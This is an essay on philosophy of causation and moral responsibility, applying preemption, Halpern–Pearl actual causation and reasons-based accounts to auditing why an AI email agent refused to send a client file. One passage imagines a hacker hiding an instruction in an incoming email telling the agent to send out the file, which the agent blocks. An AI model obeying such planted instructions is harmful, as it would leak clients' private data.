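### Can artificial agents respond to reasons?

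Two doctoral theses apply reasons-responsiveness to artificial agents, and both conclude that such agents could be moral agents in principle but are not yet. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) considers large language models and systems that learn from rewards through reinforcement learning. She argues that they lack mental states, and so cannot act intentionally, whether mental states depend on how we can best interpret a system's behaviour or on its internal representations. She also argues that they lack moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons. Her claims about existing systems date from January 2025, so later models could weaken some of them without affecting her account of what moral agency requires.

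Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, is more optimistic about responsiveness, and uses an imagined "moral decision machine" to argue that an artificial system can respond to moral reasons. But he denies that the machine would be responsible for its decisions, because it defers to others about morality. He also argues that designed systems generally lack autonomy, and suggests that artificial agents might acquire both autonomy and moral responsiveness if they evolved. His division resembles Fischer and Ravizza's distinction between responsiveness and ownership, since a system might have responsiveness without ownership.

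Neither argument gives an auditor grounds to stop looking for operative reasons, since Semler and Gudmunsen could both accept that bank details led the email agent to decline.

### What counts as the same mechanism?

The main objection to Fischer and Ravizza is that their theory does not settle when two scenarios involve the same mechanism. Michael Bratman raised it by asking about Judith, a peaceful woman who attacks a friend after scientists secretly implant in her a strong but resistible desire to be violent. Fischer and Ravizza say that she is not responsible because she has not taken responsibility for the "manipulation mechanism" behind the attack. Bratman asked what this mechanism is. He argued that it cannot be simply the way the desire motivates her, nor the earlier history of how the scientists implanted it.

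In reply, Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no worked-out theory of when two mechanisms count as the same. They rely on divisions that seem natural, try to apply them consistently, and ask readers to judge their theory of responsibility by how well it handles difficult cases. They think it is clear enough that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning whose inputs someone has implanted or is controlling electronically.

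This is a reasonable reply for Jones, because almost everyone would distinguish his own reasoning from Black's device. But the choice of mechanism can change the verdict. If we describe the ticket buyer's mechanism so narrowly that it includes the $50 price, we can't vary the price without changing the mechanism. If we describe Jones's mechanism so broadly that it includes Black's device, no reason would lead to a vote for the Democrat. Intuition rules out both extremes, but it helps less when the backup is part of how the agent normally decides.

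### Two mechanisms in the email agent

In the email case, the backup was the agent's own fallback rule about approved addresses. We can identify the mechanism as the rule that fired, which was to refuse if the file contains personal data, or as the whole model with all its instructions. We can then hold each mechanism fixed and remove the personal data from the file to see whether the data made a difference.

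| Mechanism held fixed | With the data | Without the data | Verdict on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule that fired | Refusal | No refusal | It made a difference |
| The whole model | Refusal | Refusal, because of the address | It made no difference |

The first mechanism excludes the fallback rule, so we set that rule aside as we set Black aside. The second includes it, so the test gives the same false negative as the ordinary removal test. The whole model can still be moderately reasons-responsive. It might recognise many reasons for and against sending files, and it would send this file if the data were gone and the address approved. The agent can therefore count as responsive to reasons in general under both ways of individuating the mechanism, even though they give opposite results for this reason.

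The auditor's purpose is a better guide to which verdict to accept than ownership is, because the company's developers wrote both rules and neither is an outside intrusion like Black's device. Judging the whole model gives the right answer if the company wants to know whether the agent will still refuse after someone has deleted the personal data. To find out why the agent refused this time, the company should look at the process that ran and leave out rules that did nothing.

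That gives a principled reason to prefer the rule that fired, but to leave out the fallback rule, the auditor must already know that the agent never applied it. That is a large part of what the auditor was trying to discover. Once a log or other evidence has shown which rule fired, varying the file can add useful detail. For instance, it might show that the rule fires on any long string of digits, and that it fired here on an invoice number rather than a bank account number.

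Boundaries are also much harder to find inside a neural network. Developers may write two rules on separate lines of the instructions, but the same layers of the model process both. The same components may help apply both rules, and nothing in the network need indicate which rule is being applied.

### Agents instead of mechanisms

Ginet proposed avoiding these problems by dropping mechanisms. He would ask whether the *agent*, given how the agent actually was at the time, would have recognised and acted on a suitable pattern of reasons to do otherwise. In a Frankfurt case, we keep all the dispositions the agent actually had and ignore those the agent would have had if the intervener had stepped in. Michael McKenna has also defended an agent-based theory, in which the person responds to reasons, rather than a mechanism inside the person.

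Ginet's proposal fits ordinary speech, since we say that Jones, not his mechanism, responds to evidence. Fischer calls it subtle and suggestive but suspects that the old problem will return, because we would still have to decide which features the agent actually has and which he would have only in an imagined scenario.

The email agent case supports Fischer's suspicion. The agent actually had a disposition to check the approved addresses when it finds no personal data, though it did not use it. If we keep all its actual dispositions and remove the personal data, it checks the list and refuses. The agent-based approach works well when the backup is an outsider such as Black, but when the backup is part of the agent, the approach gives the same verdict as treating the whole model as the mechanism.

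### Actual causes and absent reasons

Carolina Sartorio also gives up the appeal to mechanisms. In *Causation and Free Will* (2016), she instead analyses sensitivity to reasons wholly in terms of what actually caused the agent to act. In one of her examples, Frank shoots Furt for his own reasons while a neuroscientist stands ready to make him do it. No reason would have stopped the shooting, because the neuroscientist would have intervened, so we can't explain Frank's sensitivity to a reason against shooting by saying that he would have held back had it been present.

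Sartorio answers that the reasons Frank had were only some of the causes of what he did. The absence of sufficient reasons to refrain was also a cause. By contrast, if a compulsion drives someone to take a drug, the absence of good reasons to refuse it may play no part, because the same compulsion would have made them take it anyway. On this view, the two differ in what actually caused their behaviour. In *An Actual Sequence View of Freedom*, an interview with 3:16 AM, Sartorio adds that when coercion makes us unfree, the threat that removes our alternatives also drives us to act. An idle neuroscientist removes Frank's alternatives without driving him to do anything.

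The same idea applies to missing information in the email case. If the agent looks for the client's signed consent, finds none, and declines partly for that reason, the absence of consent is one of the causes of the refusal, but it isn't if the agent never looks. The fallback rule doesn't change this, although it could hide the difference from someone who only adds a consent form and checks the output.

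Critics have questioned both the role of absences and the attempt to do without counterfactuals. Moya Espí, in *Reasons sensitivity, causes and counterfactuals*, argues that treating absences as causes is highly contentious, and that if counterfactuals are not fundamental to explanation, actual causes do not seem to be either. Clarke (2018), in *Free will, causation, and absence*, challenges Sartorio's conception of sensitivity. If someone prevents me from learning that it is raining, the rain has no influence on my decision, but I may choose just as freely as before. A fact can therefore fail to influence an agent that is unaware of it, even when the agent's capacity to respond is intact.

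Another worry is that causation itself may depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. If it does, Sartorio's theory may seem to rely on counterfactuals as much as Fischer and Ravizza's does. Sartorio (2018) replies that, whatever causation depends on, causal facts still contribute more directly than counterfactuals to making an action free.

Fischer and Ravizza's supporters face the opposite problem of explaining why it matters how a mechanism *would* have responded if only the actual sequence matters. *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* answers with David Lewis's view that we explain an event by giving information about its causal history. Learning that a mechanism responds to reasons can give us such information even though the responses we imagine never happened. Similarly, finding that the email agent's personal-data rule reacts to bank details tells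 us something about what caused the refusal, if that rule produced it.

With Sartorio's approach, an auditor doesn't have to choose between the rule and the whole model. The auditor would ask whether the personal data was among the causes of the refusal. The answer could be yes even though the agent would have refused without the data, because Sartorio requires causes to make a difference only in a weaker sense than being necessary for the effect. But the auditor still needs a way to tell which of the available considerations were causes.

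## Causes with a backup: preemption and overdetermination

To decide whether the personal data was among the causes of the email agent's refusal, an auditor needs an account of causation that works when there is a backup. The standard legal test, called the but-for test, does not work in such cases. Under this test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The removal test applies the same idea to a consideration in a system's input.

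When a cause passes the but-for test, philosophers say that its effect *counterfactually depends* on it. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, built a theory on this relation. He held that dependence between two actual events is enough for causation but not necessary, because something can cause an effect that would have happened anyway.

### Where the but-for test fails

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the standard example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through where the bottle stood. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it plainly broke the bottle. This is *late preemption*, because Billy's rock fails to shatter the bottle only because Suzy's already has.

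In *early preemption*, something stops the backup before the actual cause produces the effect. Suppose two assassins, A and B, aim at a dictator. B sees A pull the trigger and holds his fire, so B's attempt ends before A's bullet hits.

If both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it, this is *symmetric overdetermination*. Under the but-for test, neither throw now counts as a cause. Lewis thought such cases were poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgement about them, whereas Mueller finds it uncomfortable to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle.

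The email agent has two backups, one for each kind of preemption. The agent skips the address check once it finds personal data, just as B holds his fire. The filter is like Billy's rock, since it stays ready to the end and does nothing only because the agent has sent no message.

### Lewis's chains of dependence

Lewis defines a causal chain as a sequence of actual events in which each depends on the one before. The first event causes the last even if the last does not depend on it directly. A's bullet would not have been halfway to the dictator if A had not taken aim. By then B has given up, so without the bullet the dictator would have lived. These two dependences form a chain from A's aim to the death, while no chain connects B's aim to the death.

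Someone might object that if the bullet had been missing, A could not have fired, so B would have fired instead. Lewis rejects this reasoning because it revises the past to fit an imagined change in the present. In the reprint that includes his *Postscripts to "Causation"*, he answers that the cause would still have occurred and stopped the backup from acting, but would somehow have failed to produce the intermediate event.

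An auditor can sometimes find such a chain. Suppose the email agent can check the address only once, straight after reading the file. It finds the bank details, skips the check, and writes a note in its chain of thought that it must decline because of them. The note depends on the bank details. If the agent acts on its notes and can't return to the address check, the refusal depends on the note. But the file staying inside the company doesn't depend on the refusal, because the filter would have blocked the message if the agent had not refused.

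Analyzing causation as a chain of dependence fails in cases of late preemption. Even when Suzy's rock is in mid-air, the shattering does not depend on it, because Billy's rock is close behind and would shatter the bottle anyway. Treating a shattering a moment later as a different event, as Lewis considered, would restore the dependence but count too many things as causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner would be a cause of his death because it changed when he died.

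He then suggested comparing Suzy's throw with an identical one made when Billy is absent. Without Billy, the shattering depends on the throw, and the process is the same in both cases, so we can count the throw as a cause in both. An auditor could similarly run a copy of the agent without its backups and check that the same steps lead from the data to the refusal.

Jonathan Schaffer's *trumping* cases are a problem for this proposal. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance because they obey the major, who is the senior officer. The process that starts with the sergeant's order seems to run to completion too, so the comparison wrongly counts that order as a cause. A language model may be in the soldiers' position when its developer and its user both tell it to answer in French and it gives priority to the developer.

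Lewis's 2000 theory handles trumping by replacing dependence with *influence*. One event influences another if changing whether, when or how the first occurs would change whether, when or how the second occurs. If the major had shouted something else, the soldiers would have done something else, but changing only the sergeant's order would have made no difference. In the email case, replacing the bank details with passport numbers might change the reason the agent gives, while replacing one unlisted address with another would not. However, the theory counts too many things as causes. In Jonathan Bennett's example, December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences the fire, but few people would call it a cause.

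Chains also help when outcomes are partly random. In *Postscripts*, Lewis imagines throwing a switch that turns off a reliable system and turns on an unreliable one. By luck, the unreliable system produces the effect. Throwing the switch helped to cause the effect even though it made the effect less likely. Suppose the email agent refuses 90% of the time when it finds personal data. It checks the address only when it finds none, and that check leads it to refuse 99.9% of the time. Removing the data would make refusal more likely, although the data may well have produced the original refusal.

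### Wright's NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the effect and would not be sufficient without it. The condition has to be necessary only for the sufficiency of that set, so it doesn't matter whether another set would have produced the effect without it. If both rocks hit the bottle together, each throw is therefore a cause. In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, Wright (2021) reports that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly do so when they learn of it.

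Critics ask what "sufficient" means. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses Pamela, who takes poison but is shot dead before it works. A lethal dose seems sufficient for death, so the test seems to make the poisoning a cause. Wright replies that he means *causal* sufficiency, which requires a causal law whose conditions all hold in the actual case. They don't all hold here, because Pamela died before the poison completed the process by which poison kills.

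*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) makes this precise with equations that show how each variable gets its value from others. A set of facts is sufficient for a variable's value if the variable's equation gives that value whatever values the variables outside the set take. One fact directly causes another if it is a necessary element of such a set, and a fact is a cause of an effect if a chain of direct causes connects them.

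Beckers also objects that if Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle, the test counts her not throwing as a cause, since it allowed Billy's rock to hit. In the same way, the test would count the presence of personal data as a cause of the email agent's refusal in the original run, and the absence of that data as a cause of the refusal when the tester removes it.

Beckers therefore adds the condition that, if the supposed cause is changed, its new value must not produce the effect along the same route or part of it. When the data is present, it produces a refusal through the personal-data rule alone. When the data is absent, the route runs through both rules, because the personal-data rule does not fire and the fallback rule then produces the refusal. The second route includes the first, so the presence of the data remains a cause and its absence does not.

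### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, kept the but-for test but changed the circumstances in which we apply it. They published a definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version. Let X = x be one or more facts in a model, and let φ be the effect. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it satisfies three clauses:

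1. X = x and φ are both true in the actual case.
2. There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, such that φ becomes false if we change X to some other value x′ while holding W at w. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
3. X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies the first two clauses.

The second clause permits *freezing*, which means holding part of the system at its actual value while changing something else. W can be empty, so every but-for cause remains a cause. The third clause removes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. When a cause consists of several facts together, Halpern calls each of them *part of* a cause.

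In the bottle example, we need to represent whose rock hits as well as who throws. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, and Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's doesn't hit. In the actual case, Billy's rock does not hit. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not he throws, whichever other facts we hold fixed at their actual values.

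### The email agent in equations

To keep the model small, suppose the filter blocks only messages to unlisted addresses. Each variable below is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if false.

- P: the file contains personal data.
- U: the recipient's address is unlisted.
- D1 = P: the agent declines because of the data.
- D2 = U and not D1: the agent declines under its fallback rule.
- F = U and not (D1 or D2): the filter blocks the message.
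- N = D1 or D2 or F: the file is not delivered.

The original run has P = U = 1. The table compares it with several changes.

| Run | P | U | D1 | D2 | F | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the data | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the data, freeze D2 at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the data, freeze D2 and F at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve the address | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

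The data fails the but-for test because the fallback rule fires when we remove it, so N does not change. If we also freeze that rule at 0, the filter blocks the message instead. When we remove the data and freeze both the rule and the filter at 0, N falls to 0, so P is a cause.

U is not a cause, because the personal-data rule still fires if we approve the address, even with D1, D2 or F frozen at its actual value. U is also not part of a larger cause, because P satisfies the definition by itself and the third clause rules out adding anything to it. These results also hold if a filter blocks every outgoing client file, even though the file would then go undelivered whatever the values of P and U.

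Now suppose the agent always applies both rules, so D2 = U. With P = U = 1, both rules fire. Removing only the data leaves D2 at 1, and approving only the address leaves D1 at 1. Freezing either rule at its actual value doesn't help, because that value alone keeps N at 1. If we change both inputs, N falls to 0. So P and U are a cause only together, and each is part of that cause.

The original and updated definitions let us suppose that variables had values they did not actually have, subject to some restrictions. If we suppose that the address is approved, the data makes a difference, and if we suppose that the data is absent, the address does. Each therefore counts as a cause by itself under these definitions.

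| Test | P when the backups are idle | U when the backups are idle | P and U when both rules fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Not a cause | Not a cause | Neither is a cause |
| NESS | Cause | Not a cause | Each is a cause |
| Original and updated Halpern–Pearl | Cause | Not a cause | Each is a cause |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | Cause | Not a cause | Each is part of a joint cause |

Halpern sees an advantage in calling each input only part of a cause, because this distinguishes an agent that refuses when either condition holds from one that refuses only when both hold. For the second agent, each condition passes the but-for test and is a cause by itself. Under the earlier definitions, each condition is a cause by itself for both agents.

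The earlier definitions also give odd results when they allow many imaginary changes. In an example from Jonathan Livengood, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. If there is also a third candidate who receives no votes, B's two supporters become causes of A's victory under these definitions, because we can imagine eight of A's voters switching to the third candidate, who would then need only one of B's supporters to tie with A. The modified definition does not allow us to move the eight voters.

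The equations also show a limit of any removal test. An agent that skips the fallback rule after finding personal data and an agent that always applies both rules each deliver the file exactly when P = U = 0. A tester who tries all four combinations of inputs and records only deliveries will therefore get identical results from the two. The agents differ only in the value of D2 when P = U = 1.

### Does the choice of variables decide the answer?

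In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl accept that C can be a cause of E in one model but not in a closely related one. If a model of the bottle includes only the two throws and the shattering, Suzy and Billy have symmetrical roles, and the definition cannot distinguish between them. If we model the email agent as N = P or U, the data and the address count as parts of a joint cause even if the fallback rule never fired.

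Halpern shows that adding a variable can also change which events count as causes. Suppose lightning and a dropped match start a forest fire together, and either would have been enough alone. If we add a variable for "a match without lightning" and say the fire occurs if either that variable is true or lightning strikes, only the lightning is a cause. Halpern defends this result on the grounds that the choice of variables shows which differences we care about.

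That is reasonable when two models are used to answer different questions, but it does not allow an auditor to choose whichever equations favour a preferred explanation. "D2 = U" and "D2 = U and not D1" give different conditions for the fallback rule to fire, and the auditor can check the agent's code or logs to see which is correct. The objection is more serious for neural networks, where researchers must first decide which groups of numbers to treat as variables.

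The range of values a variable can take may also matter. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Under the modified definition, Jane is not part of a cause. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane becomes part of a cause, because Bob would have survived only if both women had given less. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's role should depend on options that Julie did not take. He proposes treating a possible cause as preempted only if independent evidence supports this.

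Ned Hall's railway switch poses a harder problem. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks meet again before the station. Flipping the switch doesn't seem to cause the train's arrival. But if the model has a variable for each track, we can hold fixed the fact that the train is not on the left track and suppose the engineer leaves the switch alone. The train is then on neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause.

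Halpern replies that we should disregard situations that are less normal than the actual one, and that this imagined situation is less normal because a train goes where its switch sends it. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), he had already combined causation with a theory of what normally happens, having concluded that structural equations alone are not enough.

This reply creates a difficulty for the email case. If we leave out the filter and keep the address unlisted, the agent's equations have the same form as the train's. Whether the email contains personal data determines which rule the agent applies, but both rules lead to refusal. An agent that ignores its own fallback rule seems no more normal than a train that ignores its switch. Anyone who uses normality to dismiss the switch as a cause must therefore explain why the personal data is different.

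An auditor can avoid this dispute by reporting, more specifically, that the data made the personal-data rule fire and that no other rule fired. The first claim passes the ordinary but-for test, because D1 is 0 without the data, and the second describes the original run.

### Is causation transitive?

Lewis and Wright both make causation transitive, so that if A causes B and B causes C, A causes C. In Hall's best-known counterexample, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive, but it seems absurd to say that the boulder caused his survival.

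Suppose a hacker hides an instruction in an incoming email telling the agent to send out a client file. The agent notices the instruction and locks the file, which keeps it inside the company. By transitivity, the attack caused the file to stay there, although nobody would otherwise have tried to send it.

Lewis accepted such conclusions. He argued that we resist them because boulders generally endanger hikers, and we confuse this with what happened on one occasion. Others reject transitivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis needed transitivity to explain preemption, so a theory that explains preemption in another way can do without it. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition is one such theory. It does not count the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival, because without the boulder he survives whether or not we hold his ducking fixed.

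Freezing can also produce false positives. In a case from Christopher Hitchcock, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we freeze the poison and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. Yet the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote. Similarly, a security team might attack an email system only after switching on its filter. If we freeze the attack, the filter counts as a cause of the file's safety, although the file was in no danger until the team switched the filter on. Halpern concedes that none of the three definitions handles Hitchcock's case without also using an account of what is normal.

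### Missed causes in neural networks

Mueller warns that ablating one component at a time misses redundant causes, and argues that non-transitivity is another problem for the method. One component may affect a second, and the second may affect the output, even though ablating the first leaves the output unchanged. Researchers who keep only the components whose ablation changes the output can therefore miss the steps by which the network reached an intermediate result.

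Mueller illustrates this with Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list from 3 to 4. Earlier researchers had found a feature, a recognisable pattern of activity inside the network, that promotes the next item in a list, but their diagram did not show what activated it. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's activity, instead of the model's answer, as the effect. He found earlier features that respond to particular numbers, then to lists of numbers, and then to increasing sequences. Changing the target also helps with the email agent, because the data clearly affects whether the personal-data rule fires even when it does not affect delivery.

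Ablation can miss redundant causes. For example, if two neurons each push a third almost to its maximum, removing either one barely affects the third. Mueller recommends searching over groups of components, but the number of possible groups grows too quickly to test them all. He also recommends activating components artificially to see whether they produce the behaviour. This can reveal redundant causes, but an idle backup would also pass the test, because it can produce the behaviour too.

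Mueller classifies backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when researchers ablate others, as a case of preemption. He says ordinary ablation finds the main component but misses the backup until the main one is gone. This is true only if the backup replaces only part of the lost function. A backup that compensated fully would hide the main component as well, just as Billy's rock hides the effect of Suzy's throw. Missing the main component is the worse mistake for someone looking for the operative reason, since an idle backup did not help cause the output.

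Researchers had already found preemption in language models by 2024, but Mueller wrote that year that nobody had yet shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. That would require a group of components that had the same effect on the output whether some or all of them were active. More often, each component adds a measurable amount, so ablating it alone reveals its contribution. But researchers commonly discard components whose effects fall below a chosen threshold, so they can easily miss a cause that is one of many contributing to the same effect.

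## Reasons held in reserve

An idle backup does not help cause a decision, but the decision-maker may have accepted it as a good reason all along. Suppose Nadia gives £500 to a flood appeal because she wants to help. She also knows that the gift will lower her tax bill, and the saving alone might have been enough to make her give.

Nadia may or may not have donated partly to save tax, and the possibilities are easy to confuse. She may agree that the saving counts in favour of donating, yet be someone who would never donate for that reason. The saving may instead be in reserve, so that she donated only to help but would have donated to save tax if she had not cared about the flood. Or both reasons may have moved her, either because each was enough alone, which is called overdetermination, or because she needed both.

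If Nadia would never give to save tax, removing her wish to help stops the gift. If the tax saving is only a reserve reason, or if both reasons moved her and each was enough, she still gives when we remove either one. The removal test therefore can't distinguish a reserve reason from one that moved her alongside another sufficient reason. We do distinguish them in ordinary speech, where we would say that Nadia gave partly to save tax only if the saving actually moved her. But some philosophers have argued that a reserve reason should count too.

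### Lehrer's lawyer

The argument began with beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* says a belief is *based on* a reason if and only if that is a reason for which the person holds it. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, explains that someone can have excellent evidence for a belief and still hold it unjustifiably, because they have not connected the two. On the standard view, the connection is causal, so the evidence must produce or sustain the belief.

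In 1971, Keith Lehrer offered a counterexample. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone assumes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and a reading convinces him that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes back over the evidence, finds a complicated argument that proves the client innocent, and sees that it does. But he badly wants the murderer of all eight victims to have been found, and only his faith in the cards, not the argument, can overcome that desire. Lehrer thinks that the lawyer nevertheless knows, through the argument, that his client is innocent. If so, a belief can be based on a reason that does not cause it.

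The more clearly Alvin Goldman imagined the cards alone causing the belief, the less it seemed to him that the lawyer knew anything. Robert Audi pointed out that the lawyer would have believed the opposite verdict if the cards had given it. Korcz replies that we can change the story so that the cards are reliable and the lawyer knows it. That answers Audi's objection about luck but not Goldman's, because the argument still plays no part in producing the belief.

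Both sides agree that the cards caused the lawyer's belief, since Lehrer stipulates that the argument could not have. They disagree about whether the lawyer's recognition of a good argument is enough to justify his belief.

### Swain's pseudo-overdetermination

Marshall Swain wanted to accept Lehrer's verdict while keeping a link between basing and causation. He proposed that a belief can also be based on a reason that *would* have caused it in suitable circumstances. He called such a reason a pseudo-overdeterminant. If c is the reason and e is the belief, c pseudo-overdetermines e if and only if:

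1. c is not a cause of e; and
2. there is a set D of actual events, each of them a cause of e, such that if no member of D had occurred but c and e had occurred anyway, a causal chain would have led from c to e, with c causally prior to e.

On Swain's account, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it, genuinely overdetermines it or pseudo-overdetermines it. The belief is also based on any reason that stands in one of these relations to another of its grounds, so a long chain of reasoning can supply many grounds.

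The words "and e had occurred anyway" distinguish Swain's condition from a removal test. In a removal test, we take away the cards and see whether the lawyer still believes in his client's innocence. He doesn't, because his desire to see the case closed again prevents the belief. His argument is therefore a reason that he accepts but does not act on, rather than a backup. Swain instead has us suppose that the cards are gone and the lawyer believes in the client's innocence anyway. The desire then can't be preventing the belief, and since it was the only obstacle, the argument would have caused the belief.

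Korcz gives an example to distinguish Swain's condition from the simpler condition that the reason would have caused the belief if the actual cause had not. Without the card reading, the lawyer might have gone out, been hit by a bus and never formed the belief. The simpler condition would then fail, but Swain's would not, because it considers only cases where the person still holds the belief and their other beliefs, reasons and doubts change as little as possible.

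### Does this turn a reserve into a ground?

One worry about Swain's definition is that it can count a reason that did nothing as a ground for a belief. In Joseph Tolliver's example, a physics student measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period. She knows that each quantity determines the other. According to Tolliver, if she had never measured the length but somehow still held both beliefs, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's account would therefore make each belief a ground for the other, even though she never reasoned from period to length.

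A defender can reply that the student would have to draw a new inference, and that Swain's condition forbids such changes to her state of mind. This works for the pendulum because the student has never made that inference. But the lawyer has already reasoned through his argument, so it still counts as a ground. If we extend the account from beliefs to actions, so does a real reserve like Nadia's tax saving, which needs no new inference either.

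Korcz's own counterexample is harder to answer. His doubtful lawyer reads the cards as showing that her client is innocent purely because of his character, so she dismisses the real proof, that he could not have obtained the murder weapon. Without the cards, she would lose her doubts, and the proof could then convince her. Swain's account therefore implies that her belief is based on an argument she rejects. Someone could insist that she would keep her doubts without the cards, but the doubts would then have a new cause or none, and Korcz argues that this departs further from the actual situation than her losing them.

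Jonathan Kvanvig noticed that the reasons that would have caused a belief can form a queue. If the lawyer has also visited a fortune teller, the fortune teller's verdict may come next after the cards, with the argument behind it. Swain's definition then does not count the argument, because without the cards the fortune teller's verdict would have caused the belief. Korcz accepts an amendment under which reasons further back in the queue count too. This keeps the result Swain wanted, but it makes everything in the queue a ground for the belief.

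Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes an alternative that errs in the opposite direction. On this account, roughly, a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing that reason. This turns the removal test into a definition. If one reason sustains a belief and another would sustain it if the first were lost, the person keeps the belief after losing either one, so the account seems to imply that the belief is based on neither.

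Kevin McCain's definition avoids both results by requiring that the reasons be actual, direct causes of the belief. The reasons must also be enough to sustain the belief when we set its other direct causes to zero. A reason held in reserve fails the first requirement because it isn't causing the belief.

### Henson and Herman on moral worth

Kant raises the same problem about motives. In the *Groundwork*, a shopkeeper charges fair prices because honesty is good for business, and a sympathetic man helps people because he enjoys it. Both do their duty, but Kant denies that their acts have moral worth. He credits the sympathetic man only when sorrow has numbed him and he helps from duty alone. East Carolina University's *About the Groundwork* cites Friedrich Schiller's parody of this view, that we should learn to hate our friends so that our kindness to them can be virtuous.

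Richard Henson, in *What Kant might have said* (1979), tried to make Kant's view less harsh by pointing out that a dutiful act can have more than one sufficient motive. He distinguished two things Kant might have meant by moral worth. A "battle citation" honours someone whose sense of duty prevailed without help from inclination. A "fitness report" requires only that the motive of duty was present and would have been enough by itself, so a person can earn one while also enjoying the act.

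Henson's fitness report doesn't show whether duty moved the person to act. Suppose two people visit a sick colleague. One goes out of affection, but would have gone out of duty if the affection had been missing. The other goes out of affection and duty together. Both earn the report, because each was ready to do their duty.

Barbara Herman replied in 1981. According to *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011), she considers reading "enough by itself" as a claim about strength: duty must be able to prevail whether the person's inclinations support or oppose it. On that reading, the difference between Henson's two notions largely disappears, because a battle citation adds only that duty did overcome opposing inclinations. The reading also makes moral worth hard to tell apart from virtue, which belongs to a person's character and not to a single act. Herman instead proposes that duty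 must be the motive on which the person acted. The act can still have moral worth if other motives are present.

Herman does care about reliability, but she looks for it in the motive that produced the act. In her example, described in course notes from Pomona College, a sympathetic person sees someone struggling with a heavy box and wants to help, but the box is full of art stolen from a museum. Sympathy leads to right acts only when circumstances are favourable. In Herman's view, a moral motive gives the person an interest in whether the act is right, so it is no accident when they act rightly. The notes raise a fair doubt, since people also do terrible things because they think duty requires them.

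How well a motive tracks what is right is separate from how likely the person was to do this particular act. The colleague who visited out of affection, with duty in reserve, was almost certain to come, but she did not act from duty. Someone else might visit purely out of duty today and give up next week when he is tired. He would still be acting from duty today, even though his visit was less certain than hers.

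Herman calls the motive a person acts on the "primary motive". In *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, Ferguson reports Noa Latham's objection that it makes no sense for someone to hold several motives and be moved by only one. The person who wants to annoy the neighbour, but hoovers early only because time is short, suggests that it does make sense. Latham's objection is stronger as a demand for an account of what makes a motive primary, and the Pomona notes also report difficulty finding one in Herman's paper.

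She also describes duty as a "limiting condition", a role distinct from both reserve and partner. In this role, duty leads people to ask whether what they want to do would be wrong, and to refrain if it would. She compares it to a wish to economise, which rules out an expensive car but doesn't make anyone want a cheap one. If the colleague checks that a visit would do no harm and then goes out of affection, her concern for duty has actually operated, but it isn't her reason for going.

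### The same-decision defence

American courts have had to decide how to rule when an employer had both a lawful and an unlawful reason for acting against an employee. The leading constitutional case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Doyle, a teacher without tenure, told a radio station about his principal's memo on teachers' dress. He had also made an obscene gesture to two girls in the cafeteria. When the school board declined to renew his contract, the superintendent cited both incidents in a letter.

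The trial court held that the First Amendment protected the call, that the call had played a "substantial part" in the decision, and that Doyle should therefore get his job back with back pay. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that last inference. Once Doyle had shown that his protected conduct was a motivating factor, the trial court should have asked whether the board had shown that, more likely than not, it would have made the same decision without that conduct. If the board shows this, it is not liable. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mount Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* calls this the same-decision defence. Without it, a teacher who was about to lose his job anyway could keep it because he had called a radio station.

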